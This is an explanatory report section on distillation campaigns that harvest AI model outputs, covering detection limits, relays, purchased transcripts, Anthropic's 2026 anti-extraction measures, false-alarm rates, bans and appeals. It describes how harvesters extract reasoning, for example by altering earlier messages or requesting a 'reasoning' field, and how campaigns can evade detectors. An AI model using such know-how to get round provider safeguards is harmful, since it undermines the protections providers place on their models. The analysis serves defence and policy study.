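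### How much undetected campaigns learned

A campaign that escapes detection may still collect little of value. Khilar tested this by training student models on the prompts and answers that each simulated campaign would have gathered. The main student, SmolLM2-360M, solved 3.5% of GSM8K problems before this training. After 3,000 examples from an easily detected mathematics campaign, its score rose by 10.4 points. The best campaign that every detector missed raised the score by 4.4 points, or 42% as much.

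The 42% is the highest result among the undetected campaigns in this experiment, but another campaign could do better. Khilar used one small student, one benchmark and two runs, and took the answers from existing datasets instead of a live teacher. The undetected campaigns gained only 1.1 to 4.4 points, or 4 to 18 of the 400 test problems.

The result also depends on the student lacking the skill. Another student, Qwen2.5-0.5B, could already do enough mathematics that it mainly had to learn the answer format. It gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics prompts and nothing more from 900. Prompts that looked like ordinary users' worked just as well, so evading detection did not reduce the gain. The same might be true of some skills for a laboratory with a capable model, though not of skills the model still lacks.

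In theory, a hidden campaign can also collect only a limited amount. At the 1.48% share of useful mathematics questions in Khilar's data, ordinary users sending 1,640 requests a week would send about 291 such questions in twelve weeks. A campaign could add only about 51 more before a provider watching the right accounts should notice. This allowance grows with the square root of the number of requests, so four times the traffic would only double it. But the calculation assumes that the provider already knows which accounts to watch, which is the hardest part of finding a campaign.

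### Relays and purchased transcripts

These limits on undetected campaigns come from a shortage of prompts that are both useful for training and typical of real users. A relay such as Moonshot's does not have this shortage, because its customers supply the prompts.

If a relay's accounts have the same statistical law as honest users' accounts, *D* is 0 and the *α*/*π* limit applies however long the provider watches. But Khilar points out that this match is only an assumption. An account that carries several people's conversations may jump between subjects in a way that one person's would not. A relay that forwards only the most valuable requests will also have an unusual mix of requests. DeepSeek's relay may have had such a mix when it selected customers who used certain coding programs. Khilar did not simulate relays and calls doing so the most important open experiment.

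A provider can recognise a relay without knowing whether the operator trains a model on the answers, because an honest reseller also forwards many people's requests through its own account. The provider could still act without proof of training if the operator had no permission to resell access or was in a country the provider doesn't serve.

Purchased transcripts, like those SenseTime bought, are even harder to detect because the sale happens later and outside the provider's systems. An account whose transcripts were sold could have the same logs as one whose transcripts were not, so no analysis of the requests could tell them apart. The provider would need outside evidence of the sale, such as an offer to sell the records. Alternatively, it could make the transcripts less useful by leaving valuable material out of its answers.

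### Review and identity checks

If the provider in the opening example banned every flagged account, it would ban about 2.2 innocent customers for each harvester. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would ban 22. Whether a response is justified therefore depends heavily on how much it harms innocent customers.

Human review disrupts a wrongly flagged customer the least, and Khilar recommends it before any enforcement. If reviewers confirmed 95% of the flagged harvesters and 2% of the flagged innocent accounts, they would confirm about 428 harvesters and 20 innocent customers, so 96% of their decisions to act would be right. At two hours for each of the 1,450 cases, the work would occupy 18 people for a month. At the 1% false-alarm rate, it would occupy about 130 people.

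Reviewers can catch the detector's false alarms only with evidence it didn't have. If they look at the same narrow topics and repeated template, they will tend to make the same mistakes. They could instead check whether a public product sends the same system prompt, or ask the customer to explain the traffic. Review also intrudes on privacy, since a false alarm may lead strangers to read a law firm's or hospital's prompts.

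Identity checks mean some extra time and paperwork for honest customers. In February, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the categories people most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts. A student or a two-person startup may find it harder than an established company to prove who they are. Identity checks also don't stop someone from using a stolen key, and they do little to stop a company that harvests training data under its own name.

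### Anthropic's October 2026 defences

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of reasoning harvested from Claude (the steps it works through before answering) by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens were extracted than before.

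Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that this is Anthropic's own estimate. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get past all the new protections and did not know how long the results would last. Such an estimate can include only the harvesting that Anthropic recognises, so a campaign it missed both before and after the change would not affect the percentage.

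Ordinary answers remain available and are still useful for training. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports an Anthropic experiment with student models. A student trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Withholding the full reasoning therefore made the data less valuable, but it was still quite useful for training.

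One new protection applies whether or not an account looks suspicious. Anthropic's API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks. The customer's program sends these back with its next message so that Claude can continue from them. The API now returns an error if the earlier messages, instructions or tools have changed since Claude produced the block. According to Anthropic, harvesters commonly made such changes to extract the reasoning. The rule covers every API account using Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026.

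The rule creates work for honest developers, even though it involves no accusation. Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary, and some add tools halfway through a task. Their developers may have to adopt Anthropic's new functions for making these changes. They can instead let the API drop the affected reasoning, but Claude may then produce significantly more output tokens, which the customer pays for.

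### What the 0.1% false-alarm rate measures

Anthropic also uses classifiers to block attempts to extract reasoning. 许 and Radar Digital both report that Anthropic puts the classifiers' false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check every user request and that the API returns a refusal for each one they block. The rate therefore applies to requests and doesn't show how often Anthropic bans the wrong customer.

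If exactly 0.1% of honest requests were wrongly blocked, an honest account that sent 10,000 requests a week would have about ten blocked each week. A provider that flagged every account with at least one block would almost certainly flag this one. If errors occurred at random, about 4% of 40-step agent tasks would also run into at least one block.

False alarms probably fall on a few customers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that a block for reasoning extraction usually comes from a prompt that asks Claude to include its reasoning in the output, for example in a field labelled "reasoning". An honest company with that field in its template could have most of its requests blocked while other customers noticed nothing. If such companies sent one in every 2,000 requests, blocking all their requests would produce an overall false-alarm rate of only 0.05%.

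The company can usually solve the problem by changing the template. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation or the evidence behind an answer, or reading the reasoning summary that the API can provide. A separate classifier blocks requests that could help develop competing models, and Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it too.

### Charges and usage limits

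Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude produces any output, in categories where it measures few false alarms, including reasoning extraction and help with competing models. The charge makes repeated attempts expensive for harvesters, but a wrongly blocked customer also pays for a request that produced nothing. At the 40th step of the agent task described earlier, that customer would pay for 40,000 prompt tokens. Anthropic therefore earns a little from false alarms, though probably far less than it gives up by turning harvesters away. According to 许, the company said it had forgone meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

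Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning also face tighter usage limits. The harm a limit does depends on the account's work. C's engineers could spread their regression test over several nights, but shoppers who use account A, the support assistant, would be left without answers. But a limit is easy to lift, and it reduces what a harvester can collect while the provider investigates. If the provider cut B from 10,000 requests a week to 1,000, a week's delay would give B only 1,000 more answers.

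Khilar also simulated a test in which the provider uses limits to slow a suspected group in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether other accounts take over its work. The test caught every simulated campaign that reassigned the work, but an innocent team with backup accounts also triggered it 82% to 98% of the time. Twelve weekly rounds would take nearly three months, and innocent customers in the group would have slower service for some of that time.

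### Bans and appeals

Radar Digital reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often less than two hours after a campaign began. Banning accounts this early considerably reduces the number of exchanges they can complete. At the average rate of Alibaba's accounts on their busiest day, an account would complete about 70 exchanges in two hours, compared with 860 in a full day.

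However, two hours leaves little time to hear from the customer, and a wrongful ban can shut down a company's product immediately. A fast ban is easier to justify for a day-old account that shares a private template with 300 others than for a three-year-old account with a known product. If the suspicious requests all come from one key, the provider could disable that key and leave the rest of the account working, which would also be fairer to a customer whose key was stolen.

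Customers can report wrongly blocked requests to Anthropic through a feedback button, and API users can contact support with the request's identification number. An appeal against a ban, however, concerns a whole pattern of behaviour. The customer needs to know which key and period the provider is questioning to find the program responsible or discover that the traffic came from a thief. A provider may be reluctant to share these details because they would also help a harvester learn how the detector works.

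A short deadline for replies can also lead to wrongful bans. Suppose a provider gives all 1,000 wrongly flagged customers 24 hours to respond, and one in five misses the message over a weekend. The provider would ban 200 innocent customers without hearing from them. By temporarily limiting flagged accounts, it could allow a week for replies without letting harvesters collect a full week's worth of answers.

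### Altered answers

The US agencies' joint advisory recommended that providers alter their answers to suspected harvesters. In February, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. That second aim is hard to meet for customers the provider has wrongly flagged. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments with image encoders, honest customers lost almost no accuracy, but those customers had low scores. A wrongly flagged customer has a high score, so it would receive the treatment meant for a harvester.

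The harm depends on how the output is changed. Leaving out detailed reasoning may be only a nuisance for a product that displays short answers, but deliberate errors could reach a patient or an investor. C's engineers might see their test results fall and spend days looking for a fault in their own software.

When a safety classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's API labels the response as a refusal, so the customer can change the prompt or complain. But if a provider secretly makes its answers worse, an innocent customer may never realise there is a decision to appeal.
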